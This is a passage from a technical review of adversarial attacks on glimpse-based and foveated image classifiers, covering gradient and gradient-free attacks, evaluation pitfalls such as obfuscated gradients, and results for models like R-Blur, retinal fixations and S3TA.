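| DRAM | 66.6% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| ResNet-v2-50 (passive) | 76.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| BagNet-77-lowD (passive) | 72.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% |

Changing the pixels was enough to fool these models, and the missing gradient through the policy gave them no useful protection. Elsayed and colleagues add that a non-differentiable policy may even be a disadvantage, because it may hinder adversarial training.

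The incomplete attack was less successful in Kiritani and Ono (2020), *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping Is Robust Against Adversarial Attacks*. Their model computes positions with a "where" pathway, draws fixation points at random around them, and classifies with a separate "what" pathway. PGD followed only the gradient of the "what" pathway. With the same budget of 2/255, it fooled the model on 88% of correctly classified images at 224 by 224 pixels (436 of 498), but on only 48% at the original size (269 of 559). SPSA succeeded on 35% and 10%, respectively.

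Kiritani and Ono conclude that the model is resistant to both attacks. The 88% hardly supports this for small images. For large ones, the attack left out the "where" pathway, and the paper doesn't describe averaging gradients over repeated random draws. The result also depended on the attack's settings, since reducing the PGD step from 0.5/255 to 0.2/255 raised the success rate. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining accuracy the model would keep under a complete attack.

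### Random fixation points and EOT

A random policy removes the sudden jump, at least on average. Let π(l | x) be the probability that the policy looks at l when the image is x. The expected loss is the sum over all locations of π(l | x) L(x, l). Both factors depend on the image, so the product rule gives two terms, and since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient is

∇ₓ E[L] = E[ ∇ₓL(x, l) + L(x, l) ∇ₓ log π(l | x) ]

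The first term changes the pixels at the locations the model samples. The second makes the model more likely to look at locations where the loss is high. This second term is the REINFORCE rule used to train glimpse models, except that the gradient changes the image instead of the policy's parameters.

In the fox example, suppose the model chooses region B with probability

1 / (1 + exp((s_A − s_B)/τ))

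where s_A and s_B are the two scores and the temperature τ is 0.1. Initially it looks at A 55% of the time and at B 45%. The usual classification loss is about 0.13 at A and 1.31 at B, so the expected loss is 0.66. Raising B's score by 0.04 swaps the two probabilities and increases the expected loss to 0.78. The second term gives a slope of about 2.9 per unit of B's score, which predicts this change almost exactly. With the deterministic policy the slope was zero.

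Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is the standard attack on randomised models. At each step, the attacker draws several random transformations, computes the gradient for each and averages the gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses EOT to address the usual obstacle to attacking these models, which is that a single draw gives a poor estimate of the true gradient. In the paper's white-box setting, the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the draws the model will make.

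EOT relies on the average of the gradients being equal to the gradient of the average. This holds if the distribution doesn't depend on the image, as when a model picks crops uniformly at random. If a learned policy chooses the distribution, plain EOT estimates only the first term above and leaves out the attacker's ability to change where the model is likely to look, so the attack also needs the second term.

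Estimates of that term are noisy. If the policy draws locations from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the term contains a factor whose typical size is 1/σ, so the attacker needs more draws when the policy is less random. Subtracting a baseline from the loss reduces the noise without changing the estimate's average, as it does in training.

### Approximating the missing gradient

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack models with steps that have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real model forwards, so the prediction and the loss are exact, but replaces the problem step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient backwards. If the step barely changes its input, as with a filter that removes noise, the substitute can be the identity function. The substitute should be used only on the backward pass, because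 using it in both directions made the attack much weaker or completely ineffective in Athalye and colleagues' tests. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more iterations than ordinary PGD.

For a glimpse model, the attacker could replace the choice of the highest-scoring region with a blend of all the regions, weighted by the probabilities from the random policy above. The attacker then chooses the temperature. At τ = 0.1, the two fox regions get similar weights, and changing the scores has a clear effect. But the blended crop is a mixture of fox and undergrowth, unlike anything the model receives. At τ = 0.001, the blend is correctly almost all region A, but region B's weight is about two in a billion, so the gradient almost vanishes again. BPDA relies on a substitute that is both close to the real step and smooth enough to guide the search, and a choice between distant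 crops may not have one. Averaging the losses of the separate crops instead of blending their pixels at least avoids the unnatural mixture.

### Attacks that only need the output

Gradient-free attacks avoid the problem by treating the whole model, including its policy, as a function to evaluate. SPSA, or simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, draws a vector v in which every entry is +1 or −1 at random. It then estimates the gradient from two evaluations:

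gᵢ = vᵢ · [ L(x + δvᵢ) − L(x − δvᵢ) ] / (2δ)

The attack averages thousands of these estimates and takes a PGD step in the resulting direction. Elsayed and colleagues ran it on each image until it succeeded or had used 819,200 predictions, so they tested only a subset of ImageNet.

Even that many predictions may not reveal a change of fixation. Kiritani and Ono used random probes of size δ = 0.01, which in the linear example typically change the gap between the two regions' scores by 0.004. Crossing the gap of 0.02 would take several million probes on average. Unless its other steps happen to narrow the gap, SPSA would probably never find a change that redirects the model, although a coordinated change does so easily.

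With a random policy, the two evaluations in the formula may use different fixation points. If the loss differs by 1 between those points, dividing by 2δ = 0.02 adds an error of 50 to every entry of the estimate. The attacker can reduce this error by averaging repeated estimates, or use the same random numbers for both evaluations if they can control them.

Square Attack, another gradient-free method, changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change if it raises the loss. Since it doesn't estimate a slope, it can benefit from a sudden jump in the loss. But it discards a change that only raises region B's score from 0.49 to 0.50, because the model still looks at A and the loss stays the same.

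A transfer attack can also get around an unusable gradient if the surrogate has a usable one. For a glimpse model, the attack depends on the two models looking at similar places as well as sharing weaknesses. A copy of the target that uses a smooth policy is likely to be a better surrogate than an unrelated passive network.

### Aiming at the policy itself

The difficulties above arise when the attacker only maximizes classification loss and leaves any useful change of fixation to chance. A white-box attacker can instead target the policy directly. The choice between regions A and B has no useful gradient, but the scores s_A and s_B usually do, because they come from an ordinary network. The attacker can use PGD to increase s_B − s_A until the policy chooses B instead of A.

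If the policy outputs coordinates, the attacker can first run the classifier at a grid of locations and pick the one, l\*, where the true class does worst. PGD can then maximise

L(G(x, l\*), y) − c‖p(x) − l\*‖²

The first part makes the classifier fail at l\*, and the second steers the model to look there. The constant c balances the two. This assumes that a location where the classifier fails exists and that the attacker can steer the model to it within the budget. With several glimpses, the attacker may need a target location for each.

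Published attacks of this kind mostly concern moving cameras. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) describes EAD, a system that moves a camera around a scene to recognise objects or faces despite an adversarial patch. One of the paper's tests is an attack meant to make the policy output no movement, so that the camera stays at a viewpoint where the patch works. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), Yang, Wu and colleagues repeated this test on EAD and a successor, REIN-EAD. They also attacked the system's internal memory. In another attack, they replaced the learned policy with uniformly random camera movements and optimised the patch for the average over those movements. For EAD, they also computed the true gradient through four steps.

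The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on face recognition. In impersonation, the system mistakes the wearer of the patch for someone else. In dodging, it fails to recognise the wearer.

| Attack | EAD, impersonation | EAD, dodging | REIN-EAD, impersonation | REIN-EAD, dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over random movements | 8.33 | 22.11 | 4.21 | 8.16 |
| Internal memory | 1.04 | 10.11 | 2.11 | 3.06 |
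| Policy (no movement) | 9.38 | 16.84 | 2.17 | 2.06 |
| True gradient, four steps | 7.29 | 15.79 | – | – |

Attacking the policy gave the highest success rate for impersonation against EAD, by a small margin. The printed formula for this attack has a puzzling plus sign, which adds the squared size of the movement to a quantity the attacker maximises and so would encourage the camera to move. This may be a misprint, but if the code has the same sign, the test understates what an attack on the policy can do.

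*Beyond the Patch* (2026), which attacks robots that act on camera images, also shows the value of controlling the view. It places an object with an adversarial texture in the scene and optimises the texture both to disrupt the robot and to keep the object in the camera's view. Without the second aim, the disruption was intermittent, and the robot recovered once the object left the view. A moving camera differs from a glimpse model, though, because it gets new information from each viewpoint, while all glimpses come from the same perturbed image.

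### Making the model keep looking

An attacker may also want to waste computation. Suppose a glimpse model stops as soon as one class reaches a probability of 90%. On the clean fox picture, it reaches 95% after one glimpse and stops. A perturbation that lowers this to 85% forces a second glimpse, and the attacker can try to keep the probability below 90% after each later glimpse. The final answer may still be fox, so a test that measures only robust accuracy would miss the attack. If the model normally averages 1.5 glimpses and allows at most four, the attacker can increase the computation spent on glimpses by a factor of up to 2.7.

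The decision to stop is a hard threshold without a useful gradient, but the probability it depends on has one, so an attacker can target that instead. *A Panda?* (2020) introduced such an attack, DeepSloth, on multi-exit networks. These are passive networks with extra classifiers partway through, which let them stop early on easy images. White-box perturbations computed for each image wiped out all the savings from early stopping. Some other perturbations worked on many images, and some transferred between models. Ordinary adversarial training didn't prevent the attack, since it rewards the right label however long the model takes to reach it.

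DeepSloth's results may not carry over to glimpse models, but a similar stopping rule gives an attacker the same opportunity. AdaptiveNN stops when a value network predicts little benefit from another glimpse. An attack that raised this prediction would make the model take more glimpses, though its limit of four restricts the extra computation. Lowering the prediction would make the model stop too soon. If it stopped after the initial glance, it could lose the eight percentage points of accuracy that its four glimpses add on clean images, even if the attack didn't interfere with the classifier.

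### Signs that an attack isn't working

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, stochastic gradients depend on random choices, and vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations. A glimpse model can have all three, even if its designers didn't intend to hide gradients, because it may crop at integer coordinates, draw locations at random and repeat its loop many times.

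They also list warning signs, such as a single-step attack beating an iterative one, or an attack without gradients beating a white-box attack, which has strictly more information. Random sampling within the budget shouldn't find adversarial examples where PGD finds none, and a larger budget should lead to more successful attacks. With no limit on the perturbation, every attack should succeed, since the attacker can replace the whole picture.

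The last test is particularly useful for glimpse models. An attack that holds the fixation points constant changes only the pixels inside the recorded crops, so it may fail even with an unlimited budget if the model then looks somewhere else. Such a failure reveals the flaw in the attack. Random sampling needs care when the policy is random, because the model may misclassify some clean images on some runs. The tester has to subtract these errors before attributing the rest to the perturbation.

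The moving-camera results contain two such signs. Against EAD, the attack that averaged over random movements beat the one that used the true gradient of the whole system in both tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that vanishing or exploding gradients may have spoiled the true gradient. Against REIN-EAD, the adaptive impersonation attack succeeded 4.21% of the time, while 3DAdv, the existing attack it was built on, succeeded 7.37% of the time. These rates match 4 and 7 successes in 95 attempts, so this difference could be chance, but an adaptive attack should do no worse than the attack it was built on.

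Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that white-box PGD consistently beat transfer attacks from a standard ResNet on its two fixation-based models, and took this as evidence against obfuscated gradients. The result rules out one symptom of obfuscated gradients, but a perturbation from a ResNet may be a poor match for a model that resamples the image, so even a flawed white-box attack could beat it.

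Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, made several checks on S3TA, which uses soft attention and is differentiable throughout. SPSA was less effective than PGD, as expected when the gradients are useful. They also plotted the loss as the image moved along the direction found by PGD and along a random one, and the surface was fairly smooth. In a hard-attention model, the loss could jump where the fixation changes, and such a plot might not show the jump because it covers only two directions.

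The attack also became more effective with more PGD steps. With an L∞ budget of 16/255 and a randomly chosen wrong label as the target, the 16-step S3TA's accuracy fell from 57% after 10 PGD steps to 44% after 100 and 39% after 1,000. Zoran and colleagues acknowledge that PGD may not be the most suitable attack for sequential models, but say they lacked a better alternative.

### Hard to attack or hard to evaluate?

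A model can have high robust accuracy in a weak test because it is hard to attack, meaning that damaging perturbations within the budget are rare or don't exist. It can also have high robust accuracy because it is hard to evaluate, meaning that such perturbations may exist but the usual methods search for them badly. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at a 2018 conference as robust to white-box attacks and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. They point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one.

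The table has dashes for REIN-EAD because Yang and colleagues couldn't fit the gradient computation for its sixteen camera steps onto one graphics card. Four steps alone took nearly 90 GB of memory, until they recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them, which let those four fit on one card. An attacker with more hardware might manage all sixteen, so the missing result can't count as a successful defence.

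Their experiment on recognising 3D objects also shows how much the choice of attack matters. Three standard white-box attacks succeeded against REIN-EAD on 3% to 4% of attempts, but an adaptive attack that they label BPDA succeeded on 29%. Testing with only the standard attacks would therefore have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of about seven. REIN-EAD still did better than the other defences they tested, against which the adaptive attack succeeded on 45% to 100% of attempts.

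A convincing evaluation of a glimpse model would combine several attacks and count an image as robust only if all of them failed. It would include PGD on the pixels, a search for perturbations that work across many fixation points, a direct attack on the policy and a gradient-free attack on the complete model. If the policy is random, the attacker should use the full gradient of the expected loss, and the results should cover repeated runs. Nobody appears to have published a white-box attack on a single-image glimpse model with a learned hard-attention policy in 2025 or 2026, so the most recent models of this kind lack even the simpler tests that Elsayed and colleagues ran in 2019.

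## Does averaging over fixed fixation points help against an attacker who knows the model?

Most of the difficulties in attacking a model disappear if it uses the same fixation points for every image. Changing the image can't move these points, so the gradient through the pixels is complete, and PGD can use it to attack all the views at once. Such a model is therefore a fair test of whether combining views helps in itself. Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues built three of these in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) and compared them with an ordinary passive network.

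### Retinal and cortical fixations

All the models start from the central 320 by 320 pixels of a photograph. The passive network, a standard ResNet, processes this whole picture at once. The "coarse fixations" model, a second baseline, runs the same kind of network on five plain crops, each 224 pixels wide.

The "retinal fixations" model resamples the image in a retina-like way, with the density of sample points falling exponentially with distance from the fixation point. The warped image is the same size as the original and goes into an ordinary network.

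The "cortical fixations" model imitates the first stage of the visual cortex, where cells respond to patterns over a range of sizes. It cuts out four squares with the same centre, 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, and shrinks the larger three to 40 by 40. Four small networks process one scale each, and a final layer combines their features. Each glimpse contains 6,400 pixels, about 6% as many as the original picture. The researchers sized the four networks so that together they use about as much computation as the standard one.

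During training, each of the three fixation models uses one random fixation point at a time. At test time, it averages the logits from five fixed points, one in the centre and one towards each corner. The views overlap a good deal. For example, all five coarse crops contain the central 128 by 128 pixels of the image.

The table gives accuracy on clean images. ImageNet10 and ImageNet100 are subsets of ImageNet with 10 and 100 classes.

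| Dataset | Standard ResNet | Coarse fixations | Retinal fixations | Cortical fixations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.13% | 87.70% | 88.88% | 85.16% |
| ImageNet10 | 89.4% | 91.2% | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet100 | 76.80% | 78.42% | 78.22% | 73.62% |
| ImageNet | 59.46% | 61.28% | 62.90% | 56.32% |

Retinal resampling barely reduces accuracy on clean images, and even improves it on ImageNet. The cortical model is about three points less accurate on ImageNet than the standard network.

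### Gains at small budgets only

Vuyyuru and colleagues attacked the models mainly with L∞ PGD, usually with five steps, each one third the size of the perturbation budget. For budgets up to 0.02 (about 5/255), the retinal and cortical models were roughly 0 to 30 percentage points more accurate than the better of the two baselines. At larger budgets, they had no clear advantage. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of every model without adversarial training fell to about 0% at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255).

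An adversarially trained network that the researchers took from earlier work did much better. Their appendix gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under five-step PGD as 82% at a budget of 0.005, 77% at 0.01 and 31% at 0.05. It was also far larger than the networks they trained themselves, so training wasn't the only difference. They say adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 points. They had no adversarially trained model for the ImageNet tests.

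The size of the gains depends partly on what counts as a successful attack. In some experiments, an attack succeeded only if it pushed the true class out of the model's top three. By that standard, the retinal model was right on 23.6% of ImageNet10 images at a budget of 0.02. When the attacker only had to change the top answer, as in most work on robustness, the model was right on 0.4%. With ten classes, random guessing would put the true class in the top three 30% of the time, so the 23.6% doesn't indicate much resistance.

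### The reviewers ask for a stronger attack

Two of the four reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, doubted in their published reviews that the attack was strong enough. One wrote that five to twenty steps were too few and that a step size of a third of the budget was very coarse. The other pointed out that the attack didn't restart from several random points, and that the budgets with a clear benefit were small even for CIFAR-10, where people probably can't notice a change of 8/255.

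In reply, the researchers ran PGD on ImageNet10 for up to 1,000 steps, with a step size of one-twentieth of the budget. The table shows accuracy after the original 20 large steps and after 1,000 small ones.

| Model | 0.005, 20 steps | 0.005, 1,000 steps | 0.01, 20 steps | 0.01, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet | 20.0% | 19.2% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Coarse fixations | 16.4% | 15.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
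| Retinal fixations | 43.4% | 43.4% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Cortical fixations | 42.8% | 41.8% | 11.8% | 9.4% |

Running the attack for fifty times as many steps made little difference, so the short version was nearly as strong as a longer one of the same kind. At a budget of 0.005, slightly over one brightness step, the retinal and cortical models do seem harder to fool, but at twice that budget the attack succeeds about nine times out of ten.

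The reviewers also questioned the comparison with attacks that don't use gradients. The researchers had tried the boundary attack, which needs only the model's final answer. It starts from a picture of the wrong class and moves towards the original while the model's answer stays wrong. They had run it for 1,000 steps on a single picture, trying to get the model to label a panda as a shark. For the reply they extended it to ten pictures and up to 10,000 steps, and PGD still found smaller perturbations every time. This surprised one reviewer, because with enough steps the boundary attack should do at least as well as PGD, but the result still gives no sign of obfuscated gradients.

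Another check, using the Carlini–Wagner attack, provides very little evidence. This attack searches for the smallest L2 change that fools a model, with no fixed budget. In a preliminary test, the retinal model kept 81% accuracy, the cortical model 76% and the coarse model 71%, which the researchers took as support for their PGD results. But the standard ResNet, which has no defence, kept 69%. An attack with no budget isn't working properly if it fails on most images against an undefended network. Perhaps 100 iterations were too few, or the settings put too much weight on keeping the change small.

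The reviewer who had asked for longer attacks was persuaded by them and moved from rejection to marginal acceptance. This reviewer didn't expect random restarts to change the results much. The reviewer who had objected to the lack of restarts raised the score slightly but still found the evidence insufficient to claim robustness to adversarial attacks. The reasons for acceptance in the meta-review of *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* were the paper's scientific method and its interest for computational neuroscience.

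### Where the gain comes from

The retinal model differs from the standard ResNet in several ways: it takes five views, discards pixels, enlarges some areas, and does this unevenly. Vuyyuru and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time (ablation) to find out which of these differences matter.

Averaging alone doesn't help. The coarse model averages five views of the same picture, and at a budget of 0.005 it classified 15.4% of images correctly after the long attack, compared with 19.2% for the network that took one view. The small difference may be due to chance. The lack of a gain agrees with the linear calculation, in which averaging doesn't help against an L∞ attacker when the views' gradients agree or the views don't overlap.

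The researchers tested four further variants on ImageNet10 at a budget of 0.01. Each one also averaged over five fixation points.

| Variant | What it does | Accuracy compared with the better baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform resampling | Reduces each crop and enlarges it again, evenly | Lower |
| Branched network | Splits one network into several small ones | Lower or unchanged |
| Gaussian blur | Blurs the plain crops | Slightly higher |
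| Gaussian downsampling | Keeps only the largest of the four cortical scales | Higher, but below the full cortical model |

Since neither plain crops nor uniform resampling helped, Vuyyuru and colleagues credit the retinal model's gain to the uneven spacing of its samples. They suspect this makes the network learn larger features, which are harder to disturb with tiny changes, but they didn't test it. One of the NeurIPS reviewers found the result hard to interpret. Uniform and non-uniform resampling are similar operations, yet the first reduced robustness and the second increased it.

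The slight benefit of blurring is easier to understand. A blur averages neighbouring pixels, so it erases a perturbation that alternates between lighter and darker from one pixel to the next. An attacker who knows about the blur can instead shift whole patches of pixels in the same direction. An L∞ budget allows every pixel in a patch to change by the maximum amount, and the blur leaves such a shift almost unchanged. The blur still prevents the network from relying on fine detail, which removes one source of weakness.

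For the cortical model, the ablations point to two causes of the gain. The largest scale, a 240-pixel square reduced by a factor of six, beat both baselines on its own, so reliance on large features explains part of the gain. The rest seems to come from combining the scales. Splitting the network into branches didn't help when all the branches had the same kind of input, so the researchers suggest that the four scales are different enough to have different weaknesses. If so, combining views does help against a white-box attacker here, but the views differ in scale and share a fixation point.

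How the model combines the scales also matters. The published model concatenates the features from each scale. In further tests, versions that averaged the features across scales, took their maximum, or randomly dropped three quarters of them during training were all more robust. Applying retinal resampling followed by the cortical crops gave no improvement over using just one of them, so the two mechanisms may protect against the same weaknesses.

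These experiments don't show how robust a retinal or cortical model would be with only one fixation point, because every variant averaged over five. Averaging plain crops doesn't help, but averaging warped views might, because the same part of the picture looks quite different from each fixation point. The researchers also trained only one network of each type, as another reviewer noted, so small differences between variants may not be reliable.

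### R-Blur, with one fixation and with five

A later model, R-Blur (short for Retina Blur), provides the missing comparison. Shah, Kashaf and Raj introduced it in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023). It keeps the picture's geometry and reduces detail away from the fixation point.

R-Blur first adds random noise to the image and makes a colour copy and a grey copy. It then blurs both. The strength of the blur at each pixel depends on an estimate D of how sharp human vision would be at that distance from the fixation point:

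σ = 0.05 · W · (1 − D)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian blur and W is the width of the visual field. The image stays sharp where D is 1. Far from the fixation point, σ reaches 10.9 pixels, which leaves only broad shapes. Finally, R-Blur mixes the two copies, with more colour near the fixation point and more grey further away. An ordinary network is trained on these images, with fixation points chosen at random.

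At test time the model averages the logits from five fixation points generated by DeepGaze-III, a network that predicts where people would look. According to the appendix, the researchers computed these points on the clean image and kept them fixed during and after the attack. The attack therefore couldn't change where the model looked, so the experiment is in effect another test of fixed fixation points. The researchers also drew the noise once and reused it for every test image, so random draws didn't interfere with the gradients.

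The attack was APGD with 25 steps. On ImageNet, R-Blur classified 35% of images correctly at an L∞ budget of 0.002, 18% at 0.004 and 2% at 0.008. The undefended network scored 0% at all three budgets. As with the retinal and cortical models, the benefit had nearly vanished by 2/255 (about 0.008). On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, R-Blur still classified 57% of images correctly at 0.008.

The researchers also looked for signs that the attack was failing. Doubling the steps to 50 changed its success rate by only 0.1%, and averaging ten gradients per step made no difference. Replacing the gradient through R-Blur with a simple substitute weakened the attack, so the real gradient was useful.

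The ablations used Ecoset-10, a set of photographs in ten everyday classes, with a budget of 0.008.

| Version | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Blur, five predicted fixation points | 89% | 44% |
| Five preset fixation points | 88% | 45% |
| One fixation point, in the centre | 88% | 34% |
| Without the loss of colour | 89% | 43% |
| Without blur | 87% | 17% |
| Without noise | 90% | 11% |
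| Noise and an even blur, no fixation point | 85% | 36% |
| Noise only | 91% | 30% |
| Even blur only | 88% | 5% |

Going from one fixation point to five raises accuracy under attack by ten percentage points. Predicting good fixation points is no better than using preset ones, so the benefit doesn't depend on exactly where the model looks. This is the clearest evidence here that averaging over fixed fixation points can help against an attacker who knows them all. In a separate test on ImageNet, accuracy under attack also rose as the model averaged over more fixation points.

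With only one fixation point, R-Blur does no better than a network with noise and an equally strong blur across the whole image (34% and 36%). Foveation's advantage over an ordinary blur therefore seems to depend on having several views, possibly because a single foveated view leaves most of the picture blurred, while five views give the model sharp detail from several places. That could increase the margin of the true class, reduce the combined gradient, or both. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these.

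Noise is the largest single contributor. Without it, R-Blur falls to 11%, even with five fixation points. A network trained with only noise reaches 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the 17% for R-Blur without blur, since that version has both noise and five fixation points. The amount of noise may have differed. Averaging adds ten percentage points to robustness that mostly has other causes.

Shah and colleagues also certified R-Blur by randomised smoothing. This method classifies 100,000 noisy copies of an image and computes an L2 distance within which, with high probability, no change to the image can alter the majority answer. On 200 images each from ImageNet and Ecoset, certified accuracy was close to accuracy under APGD, which the researchers took as confirmation of the APGD results. However, the guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the model that APGD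 attacked. A network trained only on noisy images did slightly better than R-Blur when the noise was as strong as in training, but R-Blur did better when the noise was stronger.

### Repeating the retinal test

Shah and colleagues retested the retinal resampling of Vuyyuru and colleagues under the name R-Warp, using the original code. They also tested a network that averages its logits over five slightly rotated, shifted and sheared copies of the image, and VOneBlock, which puts filters modelled on the visual cortex in front of a network. The table below shows ImageNet accuracy under attack, averaged over several L∞ and L2 budgets. The last column covers common corruptions such as fog, motion blur and heavy compression.

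| Model | Clean | Under attack | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
| Five rotated, shifted and sheared views | 68.3% | 2.0% | 30.8% |
| R-Warp | 67.7% | 2.2% | 32.5% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% |

R-Warp did no better than averaging over ordinary rotated and shifted views, and the attack defeated both in almost every setting. This is consistent with the original results, which were also poor at 0.01, but it suggests that the large gains on ten classes don't carry over to a thousand. This test also differed from the original in that R-Warp used predicted fixation points and a different ResNet.

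R-Blur and adversarial training each lower accuracy on clean images by nine or ten points, but adversarial training gives more than twice the accuracy under attack. R-Blur does better on common corruptions, where adversarial training hardly helps.

Other kinds of foveation have had mixed results. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of a Foveated Texture Transform Module* (2021) tested a model that replaces detail away from the fixation point with similar-looking texture. Shah and Raj cite its accuracy as 40% against a five-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.005. In *SAFER-AiD*, Liu, Ts'o and colleagues (2025) say that it helps with recognising scenes but has little effect for objects.

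Liu and colleagues also list results for R-Blur on ImageNet: 18.0% at 1/255, 2.7% at 2/255 and 0% at 4/255. For R-Warp they give 0% at all three. The figures for the first two budgets nearly match those from 2023. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they reran the models, so their figures may not independently confirm the earlier ones.

For each glimpse, their own system keeps one 56 by 56 pixel square intact and a random 6% of the pixels elsewhere. A recurrent network reconstructs the full picture from several glimpses, and an unmodified classifier labels the reconstruction. The researchers tested a version with five hand-picked fixation points so that gradients could pass through the whole process.

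| Model | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fixation points, ResNet-18 classifier | 23.3% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Fixed fixation points, ResNet-50 classifier | 51.3% | 47.7% | 36.5% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 49.6% | 42.4% | 30.8% |

On these figures, a model with fixed fixation points is more robust than an adversarially trained one, a remarkable result that there are reasons to doubt. The system draws new random pixels for every glimpse, and the description of the attack, 25 steps of APGD, doesn't mention averaging gradients over these draws, as EOT does. Accuracy at 4/255 also rises from 6.2% to 36.5% when a ResNet-50 replaces a ResNet-18, which is strange because both classifiers score 0% at that budget without the system. An attack with EOT would better show how much of this robustness is real.

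### Do people resist perturbations because they move their eyes?

The researchers who build these models observe that people aren't fooled by the small changes that fool networks, and hope that part of the explanation lies in how the eye samples a scene. One idea is that people see most of the visual field without fine detail, so they learn not to depend on it. The other is that moving the eyes provides several views, which can correct each other. Shah and colleagues based R-Blur on the first idea, although their results suggest that several fixations help too.

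Vuyyuru and colleagues suggest that retinal and cortical sampling may partly explain why people resist small perturbations, and that a separate mechanism may alert people to large ones. They speculate that people begin to notice perturbations at or above roughly the size where the models start to fail. But when they compared perturbed pictures of a shark side by side with the original, the changes seemed to become visible at around 0.2 or 0.5, whereas their models had lost nearly all their accuracy by 0.02. Perturbations about ten times too small for a person to notice were therefore enough to defeat the models, so something else must account for most of the human advantage.

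Evidence about eye movements is harder to interpret. Vuyyuru and colleagues cite 2018 work by Elsayed, Shankar and others, which found that adversarial images can reduce people's accuracy when they see the images only briefly. People move their eyes only a few times a second, so a short enough exposure allows just one fixation. If the same images reduced accuracy less when people could look for longer, the reason might be eye movements or the extra time the brain has to process what it has already seen. To separate the two, an experiment would have to lengthen the exposure while people kept their gaze still.

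Retinal resampling also had the opposite effect in that work, because adding it to the networks used to compute the perturbations helped the attackers produce images that affected people. An attacker can plan for the eye's uneven sampling, just as one can plan for a known set of crops.

Comparisons between people and networks are also uneven, because nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system. People have only ever faced something like a transfer attack, in which the perturbations are computed on a different model. The retinal model also does well against transfer attacks. In a targeted attack at a budget of 0.005, it classified 93% of images correctly when the perturbations came from a standard ResNet, but only 56% when they came from the retinal model itself. Some of the apparent robustness of human vision may likewise be due to the perturbations having been computed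 on other models.

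## Does it help if the model chooses where to look?

A model with fixed fixation points doesn't favor the object over misleading background. A learned policy could make the model more robust by keeping its glimpses on the object, or less robust by giving an attacker a way to redirect them. Finding out which effect is larger would require testing the same model with a learned policy and with fixed or random fixation points, using an attack that can manipulate the policy. None of the experiments below does quite this. Several models that choose where to look were more robust than passive networks, but in most cases other parts of their design could explain the difference.

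### A recurrent network that queries a feature map

S3TA (soft, sequential, spatial, top-down attention) is a model by Zoran and colleagues. A ResNet-152 first processes the whole 224 by 224 image and produces a map of 28 by 28 positions, with 2,048 numbers at each. The first 32 numbers form a key, which the model uses to find relevant positions, and the other 2,016 form a value, which holds the content. The model appends 64 numbers that encode the position to each key and value, because the next step sums the values across the map and would otherwise lose the information about their positions.

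A recurrent network then repeats a short loop. From its current state, a small network computes a query q. The model compares the query with the key kᵢ at each of the 784 positions, turns the results into weights, and takes a weighted sum of the values vᵢ:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

answer = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The answer updates the recurrent state, and the next query comes from the new state. S3TA sends four queries at every step. After the last step, another small network converts the state into logits. The starting state is the same for every image, so the first four queries are also the same. In a model with two steps, therefore, only the second step's queries can depend on what the first step returned.

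S3TA uses soft attention, so every position keeps some weight, and by the end of the ResNet-152 the features at each position draw on a large part of the image. S3TA runs the ResNet once and reads the same features several times, so it never takes a second view of the image. The argument that a perturbation tuned to one view may fail on another therefore doesn't apply to it.

S3TA was also adversarially trained, using PGD with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The passive ResNet-152 it was compared with had the same kind of training, so any difference between the two models comes on top of a defence that already works.

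### Most of the gain arrives by the fourth step

The main test was the targeted attack described earlier, which succeeds only if the model gives a randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing any mistake, since most of the 999 wrong classes look nothing like the picture. The table shows results for models trained with 10 PGD steps per update. The last column shows how often the attack succeeded.

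| Model | Clean | 100 attack steps | 1,000 attack steps | Target reached, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (passive) | 70.66% | 36.91% | 29.5% | 55.84% |
| S3TA, 2 steps | 72.30% | 40.13% | 33.97% | 50.40% |
| S3TA, 4 steps | 72.48% | 42.54% | 37.99% | 47.50% |
| S3TA, 8 steps | 72.14% | 42.63% | 38.48% | 47.09% |
| S3TA, 16 steps | 72.54% | 44.19% | 38.70% | 48.16% |

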